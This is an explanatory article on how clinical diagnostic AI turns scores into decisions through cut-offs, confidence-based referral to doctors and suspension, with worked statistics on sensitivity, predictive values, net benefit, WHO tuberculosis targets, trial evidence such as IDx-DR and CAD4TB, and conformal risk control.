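# Confidence thresholds, referral to manual review and suspension in clinical AI

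## What do thresholds, referral and suspension do in a clinical AI?

A diagnostic AI takes in a medical image, slide or record and produces a score that rises with the likelihood of a disease. Clinics need rules to turn that score into a decision, and three of them matter most for patient safety. The minimum sensitivity sets the share of people with the disease that the software must flag. The confidence threshold is the level of confidence below which a person reads the case instead. The safety limit is the error rate at which a hospital acts. The most severe action is suspension, which means switching the software off for a time while staff take back its work.

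### One case, from camera to result

IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, is a good example of this sequence. In 2018 it became the first AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to diagnose without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how patients moved through the system at ten American primary care offices, in a trial funded by IDx-DR's maker.

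A staff member with four hours of training takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks the four pictures for focus, exposure and field of view. If they fail, the operator retakes them. After three failures, the operator widens the pupils with eyedrops and gets three more attempts. Pictures that pass go to a second algorithm, in which separate detectors look for small haemorrhages and other lesions, and another model combines their findings into one output. A cut-off turns that output into a yes or a no. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, patients with a yes are referred to an eye specialist, and those with a no are screened again in twelve months. An outside firm locked the cut-off and the rest of the software before the trial began.

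The software can also return a third output, "insufficient quality". Of 852 people with a complete reference grading, 33 received this output, and ten of them had the disease. The trial's reported sensitivity of 87.2% leaves those ten out. If they are counted as misses, the software found 173 of 208 diseased people, or 83%. Whether they really are misses depends on what the clinic does next, since a missing result is harmless only if somebody else examines the eye. Better image capture makes this output less common. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports usable images from more than 99% of participants with a rival system, AEYE-DS, whose manufacturer's staff wrote part of the report. AEYE-DS needs one photograph per eye and also stops after six attempts.

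### The cut-off and the confidence threshold

In the IDx-DR trial, the software gave an answer for every case with good enough pictures. Other designs add another check between the score and the result. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, describes one such design for ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. The model produces an answer and a separate certainty value ψ. If ψ exceeds a preset threshold α, the AI's answer stands. Otherwise the case goes to a doctor. In clinical AI, this handover is called referral (machine-learning papers call it deferral or abstention). The simplest choice of ψ is the highest probability that the model assigns to any possible answer.

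The cut-off separates positive from negative, while the confidence threshold, α, separates the cases the AI decides from those a doctor reads. People often confuse the two, partly because both are called "threshold" and both usually lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives a tumour a 0.45 probability of being cancer, with a cut-off of 0.50 and a confidence threshold of 0.80. The cut-off makes the case negative, but the model's confidence in that negative is only 0.55, so a doctor reads the case and the AI's negative doesn't take effect. The AI calls scores below 0.20 negative and scores above 0.80 positive, and doctors read the cases in between. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.90 widens the range that doctors read to 0.10–0.90 but doesn't change any negatives to positives.

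The cut-off and the confidence rule do interact, though. A screening programme that wants to avoid missing cases might set its cut-off at 0.10. A score of 0.12 then counts as positive, but the highest-probability measure gives a confidence of 0.88 in the negative answer. Anyone who changes the cut-off therefore also has to review the confidence rule.

The share of cases that the AI decides itself is its coverage. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* reports that a diagnostic agent decided 49.4% of its cases at a confidence threshold of 0.90 and got 98.9% of those right. The second figure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Accuracy is a poor guide to missed disease, which other measures track.

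### What the basic measures count

A hypothetical programme screens 10,000 people a year, of whom 80 have the disease. Its AI flags 95% of the people with the disease and 10% of those without it.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 76 | 992 | 1,068 |
| AI does not flag | 4 | 8,928 | 8,932 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, which is 76 of 80, or 95%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 4 of 80, or 5%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, which is 8,928 of 9,920, or 90%. A reference standard, the best available test for the disease, determines which column each person belongs in, and it can also be wrong.

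Each predictive value is calculated from one row of the table. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is 76 of 1,068, or about 7%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who don't have the disease, which is 8,928 of 8,932, or just over 99.95%.

*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) attributes much of the confusion between these measures to a logical error. Most dogs have four legs, but an animal with four legs is probably not a dog. Similarly, most people with the disease in the invented programme test positive, but most people who test positive do not have the disease. The gap between sensitivity and PPV depends on prevalence, the share of people screened who have the disease. AEYE-DS had a PPV of 60% in its first trial, where 12.3% of participants had the disease. With the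 same sensitivity (93%) and specificity (91%), its PPV would be about 8% in the invented programme, where prevalence is 0.8%.

### How a high negative predictive value hides misses

An NPV of 99.95% sounds like a guarantee of safety. For one person holding a negative result it is indeed good news. As a measure of how well the software finds disease it is nearly useless when the disease is rare, and the arithmetic shows why. Write π for prevalence. The share of negative results that are wrong is

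1 − NPV = π(1 − sensitivity) / [π(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × specificity].

In the NPV formula, the false-negative rate is multiplied by π, which here is 0.008, so even a very high rate lowers the NPV only slightly. If the AI found only half of the diseased people, it would miss 40 a year instead of 4, and the NPV would fall from 99.96% to 99.55%. Software that flagged nobody would miss all 80 and still have an NPV of 99.2%.

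*Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* gives a real example, from screening for a rare inherited muscle disease. NPV rounded to 100% in every study where it could be calculated, including studies with known misses. Two of those studies missed two babies and one baby respectively, and their sensitivities for the gene deletion that the programmes look for were 91% and 94%. Even these sensitivities may be too high, because a programme rarely learns of every child it missed.

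A high NPV can also hide missed cases when prevalence is higher. A worked example in *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on medical AI, calls an NPV of 94.6% highly reliable, although the test misses one in five people with the disease. A safety rule about missed cases therefore has to specify the false-negative rate or the sensitivity.

### Trading misses for false alarms

A programme can change sensitivity only indirectly, by moving the cut-off score. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training course on software that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis from 0 to 100, illustrates this with fifteen people, three of whom have the disease. At a cut-off of 75, the software flags one person, who has tuberculosis, and misses the other two cases. At 50, it flags three people and finds two of the cases. At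 35, it finds all three cases but flags seven people, so four healthy people take a confirmatory test they did not need.

Plotting every such pair of results gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the share of diseased people flagged on the vertical axis and the share of healthy people flagged on the horizontal. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, give the formal version. Let F_D(t) be the share of diseased people who score at or below t, and F_N(t) the same share among people without the disease. At cut-off t,

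true-positive fraction = 1 − F_D(t), and false-positive fraction = 1 − F_N(t).

Both fractions grow as the cut-off t falls. A lower cut-off therefore never adds a miss or removes a false alarm. Reducing misses and false alarms at the same time requires a test whose scores separate the two groups better.

As the easy cases run out, each additional case found tends to bring more false alarms. Suppose that in the invented programme a lower cut-off raised sensitivity from 95% to 97.5% and cut specificity from 90% to 80%. The AI would find two more people with the disease each year and flag another 992 without it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and anyone who sets a minimum sensitivity has to make that judgement.

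### Three levels of protection

The same cut-off applies to every case. It protects patients on average by holding the expected number of misses to a level that somebody has accepted in advance. In the invented programme, the system is expected to miss four people a year even when it works as designed, and the cut-off does not help to find them.

Referral works on individual cases. It can catch a borderline score or a blurred scan if the confidence measure drops when the answer is likely to be wrong, but it cannot catch a confident mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that, on images of the digestive tract whose resolution had shifted, keeping only the most confident quarter of cases raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. Most of the gain came from healthy cases, as specificity rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. Sensitivity among the confident cases reached only 61%,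 so about four in ten of the abnormal cases in that group were classified as normal with high confidence and were not referred to a human reader.

Referral also moves some of the risk onto the people who review the referred cases. Konuk and colleagues point out that a model judged only on the cases it keeps seems to do best by referring everyone, and they count the doctors' errors together with the model's. For missed cases, the equivalent measure is pathway sensitivity, the share of all people with the disease whom the AI and reviewers together find. Suppose the AI refers 1,000 of the 10,000 people, including 20 of the 80 with the disease. It finds 58 of the 60 it keeps, or 97%, and the reviewers find 17 of their 20. Pathway sensitivity is 75 of 80, just under 94%. A programme that requires at least 95% would fall short, even though the AI exceeds 95% on the cases it keeps.

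Suspension covers failures of the whole system. Confidence checks do little to catch these, because each X-ray and its score may look normal. A new scanner, a change in who comes for screening or a software update can cause such a failure. Preliminary figures in the Stop TB Partnership course compare two versions of the tuberculosis program CAD4TB. At a cut-off of 50, version 6 had a sensitivity of 97% and version 7 had 90%, even though version 7 was the better model overall. A clinic that installed the update and kept its cut-off at 50 would have more than tripled its false-negative rate. The failure shows only in counts over many patients, and by then some of them have gone home with a wrong result. Those counts are also small. If sensitivity in the invented programme fell from 95% to 80%, it would miss one extra person a month.

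Vara's breast-screening AI combines a threshold, referral and suspension. In September 2026 the Berlin company won what The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls the first regulatory clearance for AI that closes a breast-screening case without a radiologist. Its monitoring system sets a cut-off, called an operating point, for each site. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* explains that the AI reports only the exams it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads every other exam. Vara says a site returns to full radiologist reading if cancer detection, recall rates or other signals move outside defined limits. The company does not expect screening programmes to adopt the autonomous mode right away.

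### Advice to a reader, or a decision alone

How much a given false-negative rate matters depends on who acts on the output. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains the categories that the American Medical Association uses for billing. Assistive software points out a finding, and augmentative software analyses or measures it. In both cases a physician interprets the result. Autonomous software reaches the clinical conclusion itself and has three levels. At the first, it offers options that a physician must put into effect; at the second, it starts an action that a physician can override; and at the third, it acts unless a physician steps in. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data-protection law, adds a category for partial automation, which includes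 AI with a referral rule because the software decides most cases and refers certain others to a person.

Most imaging AI that the FDA has authorised still advises a reader or sorts the reading queue, as Mastrianni and colleagues note. A radiologist may then catch what the software missed. If the AI instead removes the cases it judges negative from the queue, which is called rule-out, disease is detected only when both the AI and the radiologist flag the case. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) shows that such a device can miss disease that a radiologist would have caught, but also spares some healthy people a false alarm.

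The size of the loss depends on whether the AI and the radiologist miss the same people. Suppose the radiologist in the invented programme, reading alone, finds 72 of the 80 diseased people, and the AI passes 76 of the 80 on to the radiologist. If the AI's four misses are all among the radiologist's eight, the pair still find 72 with rule-out. If there is no overlap, they find 68. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that, in general, rule-out performs better the more closely the AI's and the radiologist's scores agree on diseased cases. If the radiologist instead reads everything and a flag from either one leads to follow-up, the pair find between 76 and 80, but with more false alarms. With the same software at the same cut-off, a clinic using this arrangement would therefore miss at most four diseased people, while one using rule-out would miss at least eight.

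## How high should the minimum sensitivity be?

The minimum sensitivity depends on a judgement about how many false alarms a clinic should accept to avoid a miss. People usually choose it in one of four ways. They can weigh the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm, match the performance of the clinicians whom the AI joins or replaces, work back from the number of follow-up tests the clinic can carry out, or adopt a figure from an outside body such as the World Health Organization (WHO). These methods can give quite different answers for the same disease, as they do for tuberculosis.

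### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the standard method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should test for it, and how probable it must be before the doctor should treat it without testing. A flag from a screening AI usually leads to a further test, so the lower probability is the relevant one. A simpler version with two options, acting and doing nothing, is enough to show the reasoning.

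Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the algebra. Each outcome gets a value, called a utility: U₁ for acting on a person who has the disease, U₂ for acting on a person who doesn't, U₃ for leaving a diseased person alone, and U₄ for leaving a healthy person alone. If p is the probability of disease, then

expected utility of acting = p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂

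expected utility of doing nothing = p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄.

Let B = U₁ − U₃, the benefit of acting on a true case, and H = U₄ − U₂, the harm of acting on a healthy person. Acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

In screening, H is the harm of a needless work-up, including worry, expense and perhaps a biopsy. B is what a person with the disease gains from being flagged and treated. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, B is 50 times H and the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%. The programme should then follow up everyone whose probability of disease is above that threshold. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to about 9%.

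This threshold applies to one patient's probability of disease, whereas sensitivity is the share of all diseased patients that the model flags. Two programmes that both act at 2% can have different sensitivities, because a better model scores more diseased patients above 2%. The 2% cut-off also works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 people it scores at 2% have the disease.

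Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula fails for recurrent blood clots. Doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding a new clot, which is the event that treatment should prevent, so the formula counts the clot twice, as the disease and as its harm. They instead take the underlying condition as certain, and treatment is then worthwhile when the risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 2.5%. This correction matters for software that predicts future events, but the original formula usually holds for software that looks for disease already present in an image.

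### From weights to a sensitivity

To turn these weights into a minimum sensitivity, a programme can compare the cut-offs open to it. Net benefit, a measure that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, puts cases found and false alarms on one scale. For n people and a threshold probability p_t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t).

The last factor sets how much a false alarm counts against a case found. When p_t is 1/51, the factor is 1/50, so 50 false alarms cancel out one case found. The table applies the measure to the invented programme, using the two cut-offs from the previous section and a stricter one. The last three columns give net benefit per 10,000 people under three judgements of how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

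| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Miss = 50 | Miss = 200 | Miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 72 | 496 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 76 | 992 | 56.2 | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| 97.5% | 80% | 78 | 1,984 | 38.3 | 68.1 | 76.0 |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the programme does best with a sensitivity of 90%. Going from 90% to 95% finds four more people but adds 496 false alarms, or 124 for each extra case. Going on to 97.5% adds 496 false alarms for each extra case. So 95% is the best of the three only if a miss is between 124 and 496 times as bad as a false alarm. A programme that writes 95% into its rules has accepted a ratio in that range, even if nobody discussed it.

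People rarely agree on one exchange rate. Analysts therefore plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, and compare it with the net benefit of following up everyone and of following up nobody. If one option has the highest net benefit over the whole range that people find reasonable, they don't need to agree on a single rate.

### Who should supply the weights?

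Patients have an obvious claim, and Djulbegovic and colleagues build their preferences into the formula. The threshold becomes

p_t = V × (harm of treatment) / (R × M),

where M is the risk of a bad outcome without treatment, R is the proportion of that risk that treatment removes, and V is how much the patient minds the harm of treatment relative to the bad outcome. Suppose treatment harms 1% of patients and halves a 40% risk. For a patient who minds both equally, V is 1 and the threshold is 5%. For one who minds the harm of treatment twice as much, it is 10%.

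V is hard to get reliably from patients. In *Benefit or Harm Framing Influences People's Reported Threshold Probabilities*, Hamm (2015) found that the thresholds people gave for antibiotics for strep throat changed when the question stressed benefit or harm. Experts' figures can also be unreliable. Many guidelines class a five-year risk of recurrent clots above 30% as high and a risk of 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how those limits were calculated.

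A screening programme also has to use the same cut-off for many people, so it can't follow each person's preferences. With an infectious disease, a miss also harms the patient's family and neighbours, which patients may not consider when weighing the errors. It makes sense for patients and the public to say how bad each error is, and for the programme to add the financial costs and publish how many false positives it will accept to avoid one miss. A manufacturer's default cut-off is a poor substitute, because the manufacturer doesn't know the prevalence or the budget at each site.

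### The number of follow-up tests

Somebody has to examine everyone the AI flags. Partly for this reason, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) treats the cut-off as the programme's decision, one that depends on local prevalence and on how many confirmatory tests the health system can do.

Suppose the invented programme can examine 1,068 people a year, the number the AI flags at 95% sensitivity. Managers then lower the cut-off to reach 97.5%, and the AI flags 2,062. If appointments go to whoever books first, only about half of the flagged people get one, and the programme finds about 40 cases a year instead of 76. If appointments go to the people with the highest scores, the programme examines the same people as before and still finds 76. Raising the sensitivity target without adding appointments therefore can't increase the number of cases found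 and may reduce it.

However, capacity can change, and a minimum chosen to fit this year's budget easily becomes permanent. A programme that accepts 90% sensitivity because it has too few appointments should also record the sensitivity it would choose if it had enough, so that people can see how many missed cases the shortage causes.

### The WHO target for tuberculosis

In tuberculosis screening, people whose X-rays get a high score go on to a sputum test. WHO's first target for such a screening step, published in 2014, was 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. WHO replaced it with *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), which sets out for developers what a new test should achieve, whatever its technology. WHO calls these criteria "indicative rather than absolute".

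The new profiles give three pairs of figures.

| Use of the test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The only screening test before diagnosis | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| One of two screening tests in sequence | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| A cheap test for places that current screening can't reach | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

WHO's modellers started from the whole pathway, requiring screening and diagnosis together to find at least 60% of the tuberculosis in a population. They also wanted about 5% of the people sent for diagnosis to have the disease, because researchers have evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups with a similar prevalence. They then fixed either sensitivity or specificity and calculated the other. The minimum figures apply to populations where at least 1% of people have tuberculosis, and the optimal figures apply down to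 0.25%.

The minimum specificity for a single test went up because, at lower specificity, too few of the people flagged have tuberculosis. Among 10,000 people with 1% prevalence, a test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity flags 90 people with tuberculosis and 2,970 without, so 2.9% of those flagged have the disease. At 80% specificity the share is 4.3%, close to the goal. No test in the model met the goals at a prevalence of 0.1%.

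The final numbers also depended on a vote in which a group of experts rated each figure, with 80% agreement counting as consensus. The group did not reach consensus on a minimum specificity of 50% for a test used in sequence or a minimum sensitivity of 50% for the cheap test, and it raised both to 60%.

WHO had to relax its own rule to allow a minimum sensitivity of 60%, because the full pathway then finds only half of the cases. The argument for the lower minimum is that sensitivity is measured only among people who take the test, so a less sensitive test can find more cases if it reaches more people. A cheap test with 60% sensitivity that reaches nine in ten people finds 54% of all cases, while an X-ray programme with 90% sensitivity that reaches half of the people finds 45%.

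Researchers also use WHO's figures in settings unlike those it modelled. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, chose a cut-off to match WHO's target sensitivity. In their sample, 15.3% had tuberculosis. At that prevalence, about 35% of the people flagged by a test that just met the 2014 target would have the disease, compared with 2.9% in a community with 1% prevalence. In the same sample, 91.5% had at least one symptom, and WHO now advises sending people with symptoms straight for diagnosis.

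### How real software measured up

Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, tested CAD4TB version 7 against the 2014 target. They pooled five South African studies that looked for tuberculosis in the community, and compared 501 people who had the disease with 938 who didn't. The reference standard was a molecular sputum test called Xpert Ultra, a sputum culture, or both.

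The software missed the target and would also fall short of both 90% profiles from 2025. At a cut-off of 5 out of 100, its sensitivity was 90.4%, but its specificity was only 44.9%. With specificity at about 70%, sensitivity was 76.2%. At the developer's own cut-off of 50, the software detected only 62.1% of the people with tuberculosis.

The shortfall in specificity may be smaller in practice. Most participants were included because they had symptoms, a risk factor or an abnormal X-ray, and disease is easier to rule out in healthy people with none of these. Scott and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that leaving such people out makes specificity look much worse than it is.

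Performance also varied between groups. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. It was 0.85 for people without HIV and 0.76 for people with HIV. The software also did worse in people over 55, people who had had tuberculosis before and people without symptoms. Sensitivity can therefore be below 90% for people with HIV even when it is 90% overall. Lowering the cut-off for them would find more cases, but the software separates sick from healthy less well in this group, so each extra case found would bring more false alarms than it would in people without HIV.

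Even so, the software saved money when Scott and colleagues modelled 10,000 people, 100 of whom (1%) had tuberculosis. They compared giving everyone the sputum test with testing only those the software flagged.

| Who takes the sputum test | Tests | Cases found | People wrongly diagnosed | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 198 | $4,698 |
| Scores above 5 | 5,545 | 59 | 109 | $3,745 |
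| Scores above 24 | 2,987 | 50 | 58 | $2,940 |
| Scores above 50 | 1,082 | 40 | 20 | $2,207 |

The sputum test itself misses 35 of the 100 cases. At a cut-off of 5, the software wrongly clears about ten people, but screening loses only six cases because the sputum test would have missed some of those people anyway.

The highest cut-off has the lowest average cost per case, but a programme choosing a cut-off needs to know the cost of finding each extra case. This is the difference in total cost divided by the difference in cases found. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 24 costs about $5,700 per extra case, lowering it from 24 to 5 costs about $8,300, and going on to test everyone costs about $14,200. Whether $8,300 is too much depends on the cost of a missed case, and the model leaves out people infected by untreated patients. Including them would favour a lower cut-off.

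### As good as a person, or better?

WHO used a different standard when it first recommended the software in 2021. In three independent evaluations, it compared the specificity of three products, each set to 90% sensitivity, with that of human readers in the same studies. The specificity ranges overlapped so much that WHO saw little difference, and it accepted the software as a replacement for a human reader. According to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), six products have since met WHO's performance standards in a new independent assessment.

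Whether the software was good enough in the South African data depends on the standard. It did at least as well as expert readers, but neither met the WHO target. When the readers flagged any abnormality, they had 85.6% sensitivity and 49.8% specificity. At almost the same sensitivity, the software had 54.1% specificity. When the readers flagged only signs of active tuberculosis, they had 70.7% sensitivity and 63.5% specificity. At a similar specificity, the software had 80.2% sensitivity.

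For many clinics, matching the sensitivity of human readers is a high enough minimum. Radiologists are scarce where tuberculosis is common, and a clinic that rejects the software may have only a general practitioner to read its X-rays, or nobody. Requiring a sensitivity that expert readers can't reach would leave more people undiagnosed.

But "human performance" depends on who the readers are. WHO noted that readers in studies may be more skilled than the people who read X-rays in the field. Its draft requirements for manufacturers, WHO (2024), call for a comparison with at least three radiologists and a description of their training and experience. They also let a manufacturer claim equivalence within a set margin. If each new product is compared with the previous one and may be slightly worse, the standard can fall with every generation. The draft limits this by keeping human readers in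 the comparison.

Software may also need a higher minimum sensitivity than a person. A fault in widely used software affects patients at every site, not just one radiologist's patients. WHO found that the software could not be relied on to notice a tumour on an X-ray taken for tuberculosis, as a human reader might. Software that is as sensitive as a human reader for tuberculosis can therefore still miss more cases of other serious diseases.

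Requiring higher sensitivity from the same software, though, only moves its cut-off. In the South African study, raising sensitivity from 85% to 90% lowered specificity from 54% to 45%. Human performance is most useful as a lower limit when AI replaces a reader, because patients would be worse off if the AI performed worse than the reader did. But matching human readers may not be enough, since they may miss too many people themselves.

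### One figure for mild and dangerous disease?

A single sensitivity figure counts every case equally. Suppose 20 of the 80 people with the disease in the invented programme have a dangerous form. One AI finds all 20 dangerous cases and 52 of the 60 mild ones. Another finds 14 of the dangerous cases and 58 of the mild ones. Both find 72 of the 80 cases, a sensitivity of 90%, but few people would call them equally safe.

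The decision formula also gives a different threshold for each form. In the earlier example, treatment was worthwhile above a 5% probability of disease because the disease carried a 40% risk of a bad outcome. With a 4% risk and everything else the same, the threshold is 50%. Finding a mild case early may bring little benefit, and trying to find every one exposes many healthy people to tests. A programme could therefore set a modest minimum for all cases and a higher one for the dangerous form. It would need test data that separate the two forms, and WHO, in its draft requirements, asks manufacturers to report the type and severity of disease in their studies.

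Scott and colleagues made such a separation by identifying 44 people whose tuberculosis was probably infectious, based on sputum microscopy, bacteria in coughed air or cavities in the lung. The software flagged all 44 at a cut-off of 5 and 41 at a cut-off of 10. This is encouraging for a programme that mainly aims to stop transmission, but with only 44 people, the true sensitivity at a cut-off of 5 could be as low as 92%. Sixteen of the 44 had cavities that an expert had seen on the X-ray, so part of the group had disease that was easy to see there.

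"Dangerous" can also mean dangerous to the patient. Tuberculosis kills a higher share of people with HIV and of older people, and the software did worse in both groups. They need their own minimum sensitivity, because a higher minimum for infectious disease would do little for them if their X-rays look less typical.

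## How is a cut-off set and shown to meet the target?

Once a programme has chosen a minimum sensitivity, developers pick a cut-off that reaches it in a group of patients whose diagnoses they know. They then lock the software, so that neither the model nor the cut-off can change, and test it on a different group of people whom the reference standard has sorted into diseased and healthy. Finally, they compare the target with the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of true sensitivities that fit the results. If the target is 90% and the interval runs from 86% to 96%, the software hasn't yet been shown to meet it, even if its measured sensitivity was 92%.

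### Why the test needs new patients

A developer can choose a cut-off that gives almost any sensitivity on patients whose scores and diagnoses are already known. If 80 of them have the disease, a cut-off at the fifth-lowest score among those 80 misses four, so the sensitivity is exactly 95%. A useless model could also reach 95% this way, by flagging nearly everybody. The cut-off has to be tested on new patients to find out whether the sensitivity holds.

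*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of AI that reads mammograms without a radiologist. Two of the nine chose the cut-off on the same data they used to measure accuracy, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Three set the cut-off to match a human reader's specificity, and four used a cut-off from the vendor or the model itself. The pooled sensitivity was 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%, but the studies set their cut-offs so differently that a programme can't use these averages to predict its own results.

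The two studies that reused their data chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. In the invented programme, these are 0.8 people and 99 people, so using the index implies that one miss is as bad as 124 false alarms. That ratio comes only from the prevalence, not from a decision about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

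### How many diseased people a test needs

Sensitivity depends only on people with the disease, so their number determines how precise the test can be. The simplest case is a test with no misses. If the true sensitivity is s, the chance of finding all n diseased people is sⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above a target s₀, a perfect result must be unlikely at the target itself:

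s₀ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The smallest n that satisfies this is 59 for a target of 95% and 299 for a target of 99%. The calculation is one-sided because only a sensitivity below the target matters here. Each miss raises the number needed. The table also shows how many people would have to be screened to find that many cases in the invented programme, where 0.8% have the disease.

| Misses in the test | Diseased people needed to show more than 95% | People screened | Diseased people needed to show more than 99% | People screened |
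|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 7,375 | 299 | 37,375 |
| 1 | 93 | 11,625 | 473 | 59,125 |
| 2 | 124 | 15,500 | 628 | 78,500 |
| 3 | 153 | 19,125 | 773 | 96,625 |

The programme screens 10,000 people a year, so even with no misses it would need about nine months to show 95% and almost four years to show 99%. Everyone screened would also need the reference test, since any misses would be among the people the AI did not flag.

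Planning for zero misses is also risky. Software with a true sensitivity of 97% exceeds a 95% target but has only a 17% chance of finding all 59 people, so a good product would fail most such studies. The invented programme's result of 76 out of 80 is an observed sensitivity of 95%, but it does not show that the programme meets the target because the lower bound is only 89%.

Researchers often enrich the sample by recruiting people at higher risk or adding known cases, which provides more people with the disease for the same time and money. This can distort the result if the added cases are more advanced, and so easier to see, than those in ordinary screening.

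### What the IDx-DR trial showed

The trial of IDx-DR, the retinal AI described earlier, followed this procedure closely. The graders of the reference images did not see the locked software's output. Abràmoff and colleagues aimed to reject the null hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75%. They assumed a true sensitivity of 85% and calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease. Partway through, they began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and ended with 198.

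The software found 173 of the 198 diseased people. Its sensitivity, estimated with a regression model, was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The measured sensitivity exceeded the trial's endpoint of 85%, as Abràmoff and colleagues say, but the interval extends well below 85%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. If the true value were exactly 85%, about half of such trials would measure something higher. The software would have had to find about 179 people, or 90%, to rule out a true sensitivity of 85%.

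The trial did comfortably rule out 75%. That is a modest standard, but eye specialists fell short of it in the earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, finding between 33% and 73% of cases when they examined the eye directly.

The result also depends on the ten diseased people, mentioned earlier, whose pictures the software could not use.

| How the ten count | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
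| Left out, as in the trial's main analysis | 173 of 198 | 87.4% |
| Referred to a specialist who finds the disease | 183 of 208 | 88.0% |
| Missed | 173 of 208 | 83.2% |

If they count as missed, the lower bound falls to about 77%, only just above the null hypothesis value. A clinic that sends everyone with unusable pictures to a specialist can expect results close to those in the middle row, provided those people attend. Another 40 participants had no complete reference grading. In the worst case, where all of those gradings would have contradicted the AI, sensitivity was 80.7%.

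The choice of reference standard mattered even more. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same photographs that the AI read, so the system was not penalized for missing disease outside the frame. In the trial, the graders used stereo photographs that covered more than twice the area of the retina, taken by expert photographers. Abràmoff and colleagues think this explains part of the drop in sensitivity, along with poorer photographs from newly trained staff and a less selected group of patients. When a buyer compares two products by their published sensitivities, the difference may therefore come from the reference standards rather than the products.

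### Choosing a cut-off with a built-in limit

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a cut-off so that the expected miss rate stays below a limit, whereas a confidence interval is used to assess a cut-off already chosen. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proved that the method works with any underlying model and any number of cases, although a poor model produces more false alarms.

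For missed disease, the method has four steps:

1. Collect n people with the disease whom the developers did not use in training, and let the model score them. This is the calibration set.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the misses, meaning the people in the set who score below it.
3. Add 1 to the misses and 1 to n, and divide: (misses + 1) / (n + 1).
4. Take the highest cut-off at which the result is no greater than the limit.

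With 80 diseased people and a limit of 5%, the cut-off may miss at most three, because three misses give 4/81, or 4.9%, and four give 5/81, or 6.2%. With a limit of 1%, the calibration set needs at least 99 diseased people, because even a cut-off with no misses gives 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of diseased people. The invented programme would have to screen about 12,400 people to find them. With only 80, no cut-off meets the 1% limit, so the method falls back on its most cautious setting and flags everybody.

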